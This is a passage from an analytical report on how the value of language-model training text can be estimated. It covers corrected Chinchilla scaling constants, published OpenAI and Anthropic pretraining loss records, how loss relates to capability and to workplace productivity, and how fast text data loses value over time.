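- Corrected: 2085.43/(10^12)^0.3658 − 2085.43/(10^13)^0.3658 = 0.085 − 0.037 = 0.048

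A buyer who pays a fixed amount per unit of loss should therefore offer about 43 per cent less for the nine trillion tokens than they would using the constants printed in the paper. The higher exponent makes the text less valuable because the corrected curve falls faster at first and levels off at a higher floor, which leaves less to gain later. Below about 12 billion tokens, the next token is worth more under the corrected constants than under the unrounded published ones, and above that it is worth less.

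The standard errors of B and β can't be applied separately, because an error in one largely offsets an error in the other. If the curve's slope at 50 billion tokens, in the middle of the original range, is held fixed and β moves by two standard errors either way, the gain of 0.048 ranges roughly from 0.041 to 0.057. This range excludes both of the earlier values.

Leaving out five runs matters at least as much. They had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and losses up to 70 per cent higher than other runs with similar compute, for reasons that Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't identify. With these runs included, B rises to 12,530 and β to 0.452, and the same calculation gives a gain of only 0.031. Excluding them is reasonable for a buyer with trillions of tokens, whose own runs are very different, but it is worrying that including just 2 per cent of the runs lowers the estimated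 value by a third.

The advice on how to divide compute between model size and data is much more reliable. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the published equation implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team used 20. The corrected equation gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds that the advice holds under various changes to the analysis. It is less certain for very large runs. At 10^26 operations, the corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

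The correction also counts against the frequency theory. In Michaud and colleagues' version, the data exponent is a/(a+1), where a is the model-size exponent, so the data exponent must be the smaller of the two. For a model-size exponent of 0.348, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.258, but the corrected estimate is 0.366, about five standard errors higher.

### Why the floor and the exponent are hard to separate

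Over a limited range, a curve with a low floor and a small exponent looks almost the same as one with a higher floor and a larger exponent. Without the penalty for model size, the unrounded published constants give a loss of 2.40 at 5 billion tokens and 2.06 at 50 billion, while the corrected constants give 2.41 and 2.07. With unlimited text, the published constants give 1.69 and the corrected ones give 1.82.

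Three runs of a very large model are enough to show the problem. If each run uses ten times as much text as the one before and their losses are L1, L2 and L3, then

β = log10[(L1 − L2) / (L2 − L3)]

The exponent depends on the ratio of two differences, the second of which is small, so a slight error in L3 changes the exponent a lot. For the table, we assume the corrected Chinchilla curve is true, change the loss of the longest run by 0.01 (about half a per cent) and solve for the constants again. The wider range has runs at 5, 50 and 500 billion tokens, and the narrower one has runs at 50, 158 and 500 billion.

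| Range of runs | Error in last loss | β | E | Predicted gain from 1 to 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | None | 0.37 | 1.82 | 0.048 |
| 5 to 500 billion | −0.01 | 0.34 | 1.78 | 0.056 |
| 5 to 500 billion | +0.01 | 0.40 | 1.85 | 0.041 |
| 50 to 500 billion | −0.01 | 0.23 | 1.69 | 0.079 |
| 50 to 500 billion | +0.01 | 0.53 | 1.88 | 0.027 |

With the narrower range, the same small error raises the estimated value of the text by about 65 per cent or lowers it by about 44 per cent, depending on its direction. Hundreds of runs average out random errors, but not an error that affects all the long runs in the same way.

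In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found the same ambiguity in real experiments. They fitted the Chinchilla equation to four published sets of training runs with the standard method. They then searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at up to 300 times the largest compute budget. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of this spread arises because the standard method doesn't always find the best fit, but better fitting alone won't remove it. In a simpler synthetic example, two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

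It is also hard to separate the value of text from the value of model size, because many developers train every model at the same ratio, often 20 tokens per parameter, so model size and text always grow together. If both exponents are 0.35, the loss at that ratio is E + (A + 0.35B)/N^0.35, and the runs can determine only the sum A + 0.35B. The pairs A = 482, B = 2,085 and A = 1,000, B = 607 give practically identical losses for every run, yet a token is worth 3.4 times as much under the first pair.

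*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem gets worse as the two exponents get closer, in proportion to the inverse square of the gap. The corrected Chinchilla exponents are a third as far apart as the published ones, so by this measure they make the problem about nine times worse. In experiments with about 1,900 small models, sets of runs with more varied ratios of text to model size gave better predictions in 97 per cent of comparisons. Of 24 published designs, 13 had too little variety to pass the team's test, though most of those missed by a modest margin. The Chinchilla runs passed comfortably, which is another reason to prefer them for valuing text.

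Variety helps most when it includes runs with both a large model and a lot of text. Videau and colleagues also fitted the Chinchilla equation to an L-shaped part of the older grid of 404 runs, along two of its edges. The equation's average error in the far corner rose from 2.5 to 9.8 per cent, while their own formula, in which model size and amount of text interact, had an error of 1.6 per cent.

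### Schedules, tokenizers and test text

A learning-rate schedule that suits long runs better than short ones makes text look more useful early in the curve. In the three-run example with the wider range, adding 0.02 to the loss of the shortest run raises β from 0.37 to 0.39. The predicted gain from increasing the data from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens then drops from 0.048 to 0.045, because the fitted loss floor also rises. The effect is small here, but Porian and colleagues found larger distortions from warmup in the smallest models.

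Changing the tokenizer rescales the constants. Suppose a new tokenizer splits the same text into c times as many tokens and the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. The loss per token is then divided by c, and the number of tokens is multiplied by c. The law becomes

L = E/c + B × c^(β−1) / D^β

The exponent β stays the same, but the floor E and the coefficient B change. With c = 1.25 and the corrected constants, E falls from 1.82 to 1.45 and B falls by about 13 per cent, although the model has not improved. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids this problem. In practice, a new tokenizer may also change how well the model learns, so only new runs can show whether β is unaffected.

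The floor, E, depends on the test text as well as the training text. Suppose a model's training text spells a word "color" nine times out of ten and "colour" once, while the test text uses both equally often. With unlimited training text, the model learns the nine-to-one ratio, and its average loss on the spelling is −½ ln 0.9 − ½ ln 0.1, or 1.20. A model that gave both spellings equal probability would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. More of the same training text can't remove the difference of 0.51, so it becomes part of the fitted curve's irreducible loss. A small amount of text that uses "colour" would remove most of it. Large models can partly adapt by using clues from the rest of the passage, but E is still irreducible only for a particular combination of training and test text, and a seller with different text may be able to lower it.

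### Extrapolating to more of the same text

Extrapolation is best supported when the text source and training recipe stay the same. Marin, an open project that trains language models, registered a forecast for its Delphi models in advance. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description of one of these models, the forecast for the largest run was within 0.2 per cent of the final loss. That run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, with 300 times the compute used for the forecast. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models on three datasets and found that small runs also predict larger runs trained on far more text than is compute-optimal.

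These successes are good evidence that the curves can predict total loss, but weaker evidence that they can predict the value of more text. If model size and text grow at the same rate, 300 times the compute means only about 17 times the text. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, an error of 0.2 per cent is about 0.004 at 10 trillion tokens, almost half the reduction in loss from doubling the text. Mlodozeniec and Frei also found that widely different curves fitted equally well in four sets of runs, including Delphi's, so the value of another trillion tokens can be very uncertain even when the loss forecast is almost exactly right.

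Improvement can also slow down more than the power law predicts, which researchers call sub-scaling. *Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025) examined over 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters and attributed the slowdown mainly to redundant text, where new documents largely repeat earlier ones, and to a poor balance between model size and the amount of text. The power law can still hold in both cases, because the Chinchilla equation already includes a penalty for small models and redundant text can be counted as fewer effective tokens. But a buyer who counts raw tokens will overpay in both cases, and a larger collection from the same websites is likely to contain more redundancy than the sample used to fit the curve.

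Kaplan and colleagues predicted that their own laws would break down. Their recipe increased the amount of text so slowly that, at some very large compute budget, the law for compute would predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They conjectured that the crossing point might mark the limit of what a model can learn from language. Later corrections to their recipe increase the amount of text much faster, which undermines this forecast and suggests that the apparent limit was at least partly a product of the experimental set-up.

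### Extrapolating to other text

The evidence is much weaker when the text changes. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that clear scaling laws exist only when the mixture of text is fixed and the loss is measured on that same mixture. Ardalani and colleagues' experiments support this, since even cleaning a single web corpus changed all the constants. The recommended split of compute between parameters and tokens can also change. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek, which found that higher-quality text calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

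Both theories suggest that a curve fitted to web text may not predict the value of a new source. Under the frequency theory, a medical archive may contain many facts that are rare on the web, so its first billion tokens could be worth far more than the web curve predicts. Under Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, text with different long-range correlations can also have a different exponent. Under either theory, a new source could be worth less than the curve predicts if it mostly repeats common material. A developer can find out only by training on some of the new text, preferably at several scales.

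### Extrapolating to other training methods

Some changes in method move the curve up or down but leave the exponent nearly unchanged. This was true of the network designs that Hestness and colleagues compared and of Kim and colleagues' recipes for reusing text. The manifold theory offers an explanation, because different networks trained on the same text and task should learn a manifold of about the same dimension. Under the theory, though, a design that learned a description of the text with fewer dimensions would have a larger exponent.

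Researchers can easily mistake a fitting error for such an exception. Kricheli and colleagues cite a 2026 study that fitted a separate Chinchilla-style law for each optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The separate fits were unstable because errors in each exponent offset errors in its coefficient. Another study they cite found that the best batch size and weight decay depend on the number of tokens per parameter. A developer who adds text without changing these settings therefore measures the effect of increasingly unsuitable settings along with that of the text.

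## Frontier models and workplace trials: from lower loss to useful work

Leading companies train models far beyond the range of the published experiments, but they rarely disclosed the resulting losses until late 2026. Pachocki published OpenAI's record of these losses in November, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's in December. Both were writing about safety. Pachocki had proposed common limits on loss that a company would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The two records also show how lower loss relates to capability in commercial models, and a separate experiment measured how much faster professionals work with newer models. None of this evidence isolates the effect of training text.

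### Two loss records

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Anthropic also used its own code, according to a Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The figures in the table come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' results, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

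| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 0.99 | Claude 1 (March 2023) | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.904 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet (June 2024 to February 2025) | 0.279 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.876 | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.250 |
| o3 (2025) | 0.902 | Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 0.243 |
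| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | Fable 5.2 (2026) | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.225 |

A loss of 0.99 means GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent. The unreleased model, with a loss of 0.732, typically gave it a probability of 48 per cent.

The loss of OpenAI's models dropped sharply from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, barely moved for almost three years, then began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3. Don't Worry About the Vase notes how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception in between. The loss of Anthropic's models declined more evenly, apart from three Sonnet models in a row with the same loss, and began to fall faster in 2026.

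Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean its models predict better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company uses its own data and units. Different units alone could produce a gap of this size. If a token of code averages three characters, a loss of 0.9 per token equals a loss of 0.3 per character. One company's code may also be more repetitive, and so easier to predict.

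Percentage changes remove the problem of units. Between the first and last rows of the table, loss fell by 26 per cent at OpenAI and 28 per cent at Anthropic. These figures still can't be used to rank the companies, because the irreducible loss of each company's code is unknown. A given percentage fall is a greater achievement on code with a higher irreducible loss.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

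METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's record two days after its release. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, left out the unreleased model and fitted loss against release date with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for this ratio as about 4 to 10.

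The ratio depends on where the first line starts. About 0.08 of the earlier fall came in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and less than 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. Without GPT-3.5, the first line would probably be flatter and the ratio larger.

Cotra and Denain point out that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Suppose a developer's training text grows by a constant factor g each year. The data penalty B/D^β then falls each year at a rate of

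β × ln(g) × B/D^β

The first two terms are constant and the third keeps shrinking, so the loss falls more and more slowly. The penalty for limited model size also falls more and more slowly. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast with the same β, ln(g) must become at least 7.1 times as large. If the text had been growing 2.4-fold a year, the trend Epoch AI estimated for the largest training sets, it would now have to grow about 500-fold a year, which is impossible. But if it had been growing by only 13 per cent a year, a return to 2.4-fold growth would be enough.

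Much therefore depends on whether OpenAI's pretraining had stalled before 2026. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem with a model code-named Spud in about March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the company could then catch up using computing power it had already acquired. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud and that the largest training runs take three or four months, which left time for one or more increases in scale. gw calls this account the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true.

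Anthropic's record gives this account some support. In the table, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from March 2023 to April 2026 and by 0.043 a year from then until November. The rate roughly doubled, far less than OpenAI's sevenfold increase, even though the later figure includes an unreleased model. This suggests that something particular to OpenAI caused a large part of its acceleration. However, the comparison uses three data points, and choosing different dates would change it.

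A second explanation is that AI now speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. This evidence concerns Anthropic's capabilities rather than OpenAI's loss.

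*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in late 2026, offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's rate doubled once, which may simply reflect the introduction of large-scale reinforcement learning. This could explain the capability scores but not the faster fall in loss, because both companies report the loss of the model before reinforcement learning.

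Better training methods also played a part. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and often far fewer. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress. Better text may account for some of this. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared yearly recipes and corpora at small scale and found that newer corpora contributed more than newer recipes. Neither company has published such a breakdown for its own models.

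Finally, the measurements may be wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also matter if OpenAI did not correct for it. For example, if the new tokenizer split the code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.859 per old one. Loss would then have improved by about 0.05 over the flat part of the curve. This error would make earlier progress look slower than it was, but it would not cause the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

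Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all published after the models' training data ended, and found that the three sets of losses correlated strongly. This makes it less likely that the choice of code alone explains the result, but Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models or its private code.

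### A trend over time is not a data scaling law

A data scaling experiment changes the amount of text and keeps the rest of the training setup the same. The amount of text, its quality, the model's size and design, and the training settings may all have changed between two models in a company's record. The release date is a proxy for all these changes, so the slope of the line is not an estimate of β.

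Knowing the number of tokens would not fix this. Suppose a developer's models follow the invented curve from the first section, with a floor of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.32. The developer moves from 8 to 16 billion tokens in the same year that a better filter makes each token as useful as 1.5 old ones. The new model is trained on the equivalent of 24 billion old tokens, and its reducible loss falls from 0.512 to 0.360. An analyst who knew the losses and token counts but not the change in the filter would calculate an exponent of 0.51 and expect the next doubling of text to lower the loss by about 0.11. Without another improvement in the filter, it would lower the loss by only about 0.07.

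Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute in place of dates, which would show how much of the fall came from larger compute budgets. It would still not show the value of a token, because compute combines model size with the amount of text. Estimating that value would require OpenAI to publish runs that differ only in the amount of text.

### How loss and capability come apart

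GPT-4o and o3, the example from the first section, have nearly equal losses, but their capability scores differ by 22 points on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 142.5, much closer to o3. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect that gain, because the companies measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins. It also doesn't measure how well a model works through a problem. Reasoning models such as o1 write out intermediate steps before they answer, whereas the loss is calculated from predictions of the next token in an existing text, made without such steps. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI confirms that this reasoning doesn't reduce the model's perplexity. Raschka writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that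 knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge.

The table compares pairs of models from the same company. The last column divides the rise in score by the fall in loss, which gives the conversion rate needed to model the value of data.

| Comparison | Fall in loss | Rise in capability score | Points per 0.01 fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 0.028 | 10 | 4 |
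| GPT-4o to o3 | 0.002 | 22 | 110 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 10.5 | – |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 0.002 | 4.7 | 24 |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 0.011 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Fable 5.2 to November's unreleased Claude | 0.012 | 6.9 | 6 |

The rates based on a fall of 0.002 are very imprecise, because rounding could change them by about half or more. Even so, no single rate fits all the pairs. The value of a given reduction in loss is about 30 times as high when estimated from GPT-4o and o3 as when estimated from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The first estimate clearly overstates the value of text, because it counts everything that reinforcement learning achieved as an effect of the small fall in loss.

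GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a capability score 12 points lower. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

Loss can also be high for reasons that hardly matter to users. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists more realistic changes that can raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse, such as a different final learning-rate decay, an additional training objective, or test text in an unfamiliar format.

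Pretraining loss and measured capabilities have not always improved together. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists several changes from the same few months: more reinforcement learning, more computing power when models answer, and models that write out their reasoning. One of the four measures in that analysis showed no acceleration. It was based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, which allows only five attempts and no external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

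In 2026 the reverse happened, and loss fell much faster without a matching acceleration in the index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which affects benchmark scores but not loss. METR presented the hypothesis in a note that received less review than its usual research.

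Loss is still informative when other influences are taken into account. Across the 19 open models in Ivanov's sample, base-model loss and release date together explained 90 per cent of the variation in capability scores. But release date can reflect many kinds of progress, and the sample spans only 18 months. Ivanov's estimate describes how models differed in that period, not how much a given model's score would rise if its developer trained it on more text.

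### Faster work with newer models

Benchmark scores do not directly measure output. In a preregistered experiment on scaling laws for economic impacts, Ali Merali of Yale University measured the working time of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers recruited online. Participants needed at least a year of professional experience and a salary above 40,000 dollars, and a screening survey rejected about 90 per cent of applicants.

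Each participant did some of nine tasks modelled on office work, such as revising a financial report, analysing a product test, writing a crisis memo or evaluating a vendor's contract. Merali randomly assigned participants to work without AI or with a model ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5. They earned $15 per task, plus another $15 if expert graders scored the result at least 5 out of 7, which gave them good reason to work both quickly and well.

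Participants with AI earned $1.24 a minute in base pay, about 80 per cent more than the $0.69 earned by those without it. The quality of their work was also 0.34 standard deviations higher. Including bonuses, they earned 146 per cent more per minute.

Each year of frontier model progress, measured by release date, reduced the time per task by about 8 per cent. A task that took an hour with one year's model would take about 55 minutes with the next year's. The reduction was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

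Merali then estimated how much of this came from training compute. Ten times the compute was associated with 5.9 per cent less time, and compute had grown about sixfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the calculation for one year is

- total reduction in time: 0.083
- reduction associated with compute: 0.048
- remainder: 0.035

The paper attributes about 56 per cent of the progress to compute and 44 per cent to everything else, which it calls algorithmic progress. The rounded figures above give 58 and 42 per cent.

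The split probably overstates the contribution of compute. Models with more compute were usually also newer and had better training methods, so an estimate based on compute alone includes part of the effect of those methods. If compute and methods had improved exactly in step, the calculation would have attributed all the progress to compute, whatever the true shares. Random assignment makes the people who used GPT-5 comparable to those who used Llama 2, but the two models still differ in much more than compute. Separating the effects of compute and methods would require more models, with more varied combinations of the two, rather than more participants.

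The experiment also does not isolate the effect of data. Larger compute budgets are usually used for both bigger models and more text, and the remainder includes better text along with better architectures and reinforcement learning. If text and model size grow at the same rate, ten times the compute means 3.2 times the text. Even if the extra text caused the entire 5.9 per cent saving, doubling the text would reduce working time by only about 3.6 per cent.

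The results also vary with the kind of work. An earlier experiment of the same design involved 300 professional translators and 1,800 tasks. A tenfold increase in compute reduced their working time by 12.3 per cent, about twice the reduction in the office tasks. Less skilled translators saved four times as much time as highly skilled ones.

### Better answers, but not better finished work

For some of the tasks, the graders also scored the models' unedited answers. Ten times the training compute raised these scores by 0.51 points, and the best models scored above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, regardless of the model's training compute. They improved the weaker models' drafts but made the stronger models' drafts worse.

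With the best models, participants would on average have cleared the bonus threshold of 5 by submitting the draft unchanged. The experiment can't show why they didn't. The data points for individual models are also noisy, and the apparent ceiling on quality may depend heavily on two outliers, one very high and one very low, so the ceiling is uncertain evidence that better models don't improve quality.

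If the ceiling is real, the value of a better model depends on how a firm uses it. A firm whose staff edit every draft gains time but no quality, while a firm that uses the answers directly gains both. The same training text and the same reduction in loss would be worth more to the second firm.

Merali also applied the results to the whole economy, using the economist Daron Acemoglu's method, which multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9 per cent) by labour's share of costs (57 per cent) and by the average productivity gain on those tasks. Acemoglu treated AI capabilities as fixed and estimated a gain of about 0.5 per cent over a decade. With 8 per cent annual improvement, Merali estimates a gain of 20 per cent.

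The first two factors multiply to 11.3 per cent, so a 20 per cent gain requires productivity on exposed tasks to rise by about 176 per cent. Cutting task time by 8 per cent a year for ten years would raise it by 130 per cent. Most of the estimate therefore assumes that a trend measured over about two years of models will continue for a decade.

### Which links have measurements behind them

The first section split the revenue from another token into three slopes. One of these, dL/dD, is the effect of text on loss. Researchers have measured it in controlled training runs for up to hundreds of billions of tokens. Values for trillions of tokens are extrapolations, and small fitting errors can change them a lot.

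The evidence for dT/dL, the effect of loss on task performance, comes from comparisons between finished models, which also differ in reinforcement learning and release date. Patel and Han measured the effect of better corpora on benchmark scores directly rather than through loss, but they tested only small models and changed the source of the text as well as its amount.

The workplace experiments measured time and quality for piecework at a fixed price. These measures are closer to dR/dT, the effect of performance on revenue, but a company's revenue also depends on what its customers will pay and what its competitors offer. The experiments established a causal effect of using one model instead of another, but nobody assigned workers to models that differed only in their training text.

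The complete link from more text to more output is therefore an assumption. Some economic models make this link by treating productivity as the reciprocal of loss. By that rule, o3 would be only 0.2 per cent more productive than GPT-4o.

A direct test would be to train the same model on two amounts of text, give both versions the same reinforcement learning, and assign them at random to workers. It would need a large sample. If doubling the text saves at most 3.6 per cent of working time, that is less than half the effect Merali measured for a year of progress, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants.

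## Ageing studies and firm records: whether old data keeps its value

Scaling laws use the number of tokens in a dataset, regardless of their age, but people write about new events every year and their vocabulary changes. Machine-learning researchers have trained models on text from different years to measure how quickly text becomes less useful, and economists have studied what happened to firms that gained or lost data.

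### The equivalent size of an old dataset

Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, express the value of old data as an amount of current data. They train a model on n units of old text and measure its loss on current text. They then train the same kind of model on increasing amounts of current text and use the resulting learning curve to find how much current text gives the same loss. That amount is the old dataset's equivalent size, and dividing it by n gives the dataset's effectiveness. If a model trained on 50 million old words predicts current text as well as one trained on 40 million current words, the old dataset is 80 per cent effective.

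The paper's main theoretical result is that even an infinite amount of outdated text has a finite equivalent size. With unlimited old text, an ideal model learns the probabilities in that text exactly. Its loss on current text is then

H(P_now) + KL(P_now || P_old)

P_now and P_old are the probability distributions of current and old text. H is the entropy of current text, the lowest loss any model can reach on it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting current text with the old probabilities, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A model trained on current text does not have this extra loss, so its loss keeps falling towards H as its dataset grows. Beyond some finite dataset size, its loss is below H + KL, the loss of a model trained on unlimited old text. The extra loss in the earlier "color" and "colour" example is a KL divergence.

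A finite amount can still be large, however. The table below uses the invented curve from the first section and assumes that outdated text adds a constant 0.1 to the loss.

| Old tokens (billions) | Equivalent current tokens (billions) | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 74% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 55% |
| 100 | 32 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 131 | 13% |
| No limit | 1,277 | 0% |

An entrant would need 1.3 trillion current tokens to match an unlimited archive here, and few could collect that many, so historical data can still be a barrier to entry. The size of the barrier depends on how much the text has changed and how steep the learning curve is. Valavi and colleagues' proof specifies neither, so they go too far in concluding that their result immediately rules out historical data as a barrier.

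The table also shows why the discount has to depend on size as well as age. Under a rule such as "data loses 10 per cent of its value each year", an unlimited amount of old data would still count as an unlimited amount, which contradicts the proof. A small old dataset performs badly mainly because it is small, whereas most of the remaining error in a large one comes from outdated probabilities.

Old data can do harm when a firm mixes it with newer data. Suppose a firm's 100 units of text are 40 per cent effective together, while the newer half alone is 90 per cent effective. Deleting the older half raises the equivalent size from 40 units to 45. Valavi and colleagues call this kind of deletion offloading. They acknowledge that giving old text less weight is better in principle than deleting it. But the best weights change as the dataset grows, and finding them requires expensive experiments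 on the full dataset.

### Half the value in seven or eight years

To measure ageing, the team used Reddit posts and comments written between 2006 and 2018. They divided the text into periods of at least 100 million words; from 2012 onwards, each period was a single month. For each period they trained a small version of GPT-2, with 44.9 million parameters, on nested subsets of 1.25 million to 40 million words, and tested every model on text from every period.

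After roughly seven years, 100MB of text (about 20 million words) was worth as much as 50MB of current text. After eight years, 25MB was worth about 14MB of current text (55 per cent), 50MB about 25MB (50 per cent), 100MB about 45MB (45 per cent) and 200MB about 80MB (40 per cent). Larger datasets lost effectiveness faster, as the theory predicts, but each doubling of the old text still raised its equivalent size by about 80 per cent. The proof's ceiling on equivalent size was far outside the range of the experiment.

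The seven-year figure is a rough estimate. Converting a loss into an equivalent size magnifies small errors where the learning curve is flat. A change of 0.1 in the loss moved the equivalent size by about 5MB at a loss of 5, but by about 50MB at a loss of 4. Reddit also grew greatly over the period and attracted new kinds of discussion, so part of the measured ageing reflects a change in who was writing and about what. The model and datasets are also tiny by current standards, so the result is best read as an early demonstration of the method.

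A companion study, *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021), repeated the measurement for individual subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. The team fitted an exponential decay to the effectiveness of 100MB of text and calculated a half-life for each topic.

| Subreddit | Half-life (years) |
|---|---|
| History | 169 |
| Relationships | 67 |
| Movies | 27 |
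| Technology | 13 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| American football (NFL) | 6.9 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 3.7 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Ice hockey | 2.8 |

The order is plausible, since news is soon out of date and advice about relationships is not. About a decade of text is too little to measure a half-life of 169 years, so the longest half-lives mean only that the team detected very little ageing. The decline was not always smooth. Political text from October 2012 lost most of its value in 2015 and was least useful in February 2016, as the American presidential primaries began. The team attributes the difference between basketball and American football to the number of games each team plays in a season, 82 against 16. But baseball has 162 games and a half-life of 5.7 years, longer than basketball's. The team explains this by baseball players' longer careers. Because so many explanations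 are possible, the table is better evidence of which topics age quickly than of why they do.

### Ageing in larger models

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 114 web crawls in chronological order, from May 2013 to July 2024. Because some months are harder to predict than others, they compared every loss with that of a model of the same size trained on all the months together.

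A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 440 billion tokens had a loss 0.011 below this benchmark on the month it had just been trained on, and 0.145 above it on later months, which were about four years ahead on average. This difference of 0.156 was larger than the differences for news pages (0.100) and Wikipedia pages (0.044). Larger models did not age more slowly. With 220 billion training tokens, the difference was 0.128 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.134 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

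Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, raising the loss by 0.156 has the same effect as cutting the training data from 440 billion tokens to about 42 billion. This conversion is only illustrative, because the constants come from different text and a different tokenizer. But it fits the prediction that large datasets lose a greater share of their value than small ones.

Some of this ageing comes from changes in the crawl rather than in the language. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found that the sharpest yearly change in the topics of three web datasets came in 2017. All three datasets draw on the Common Crawl archive, which expanded its coverage that year, and the number of websites in them doubled or tripled. A firm whose sources stay the same might see less drift.

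Thomas and colleagues also trained a separate model, with 411 million parameters and about 8 billion tokens, on each year of each dataset. They subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where s is the training year and t the test year. This excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap. It was also larger when the model had to predict later text from earlier text than the reverse. Firms always face the harder direction, since they train on the past and serve customers in the future.

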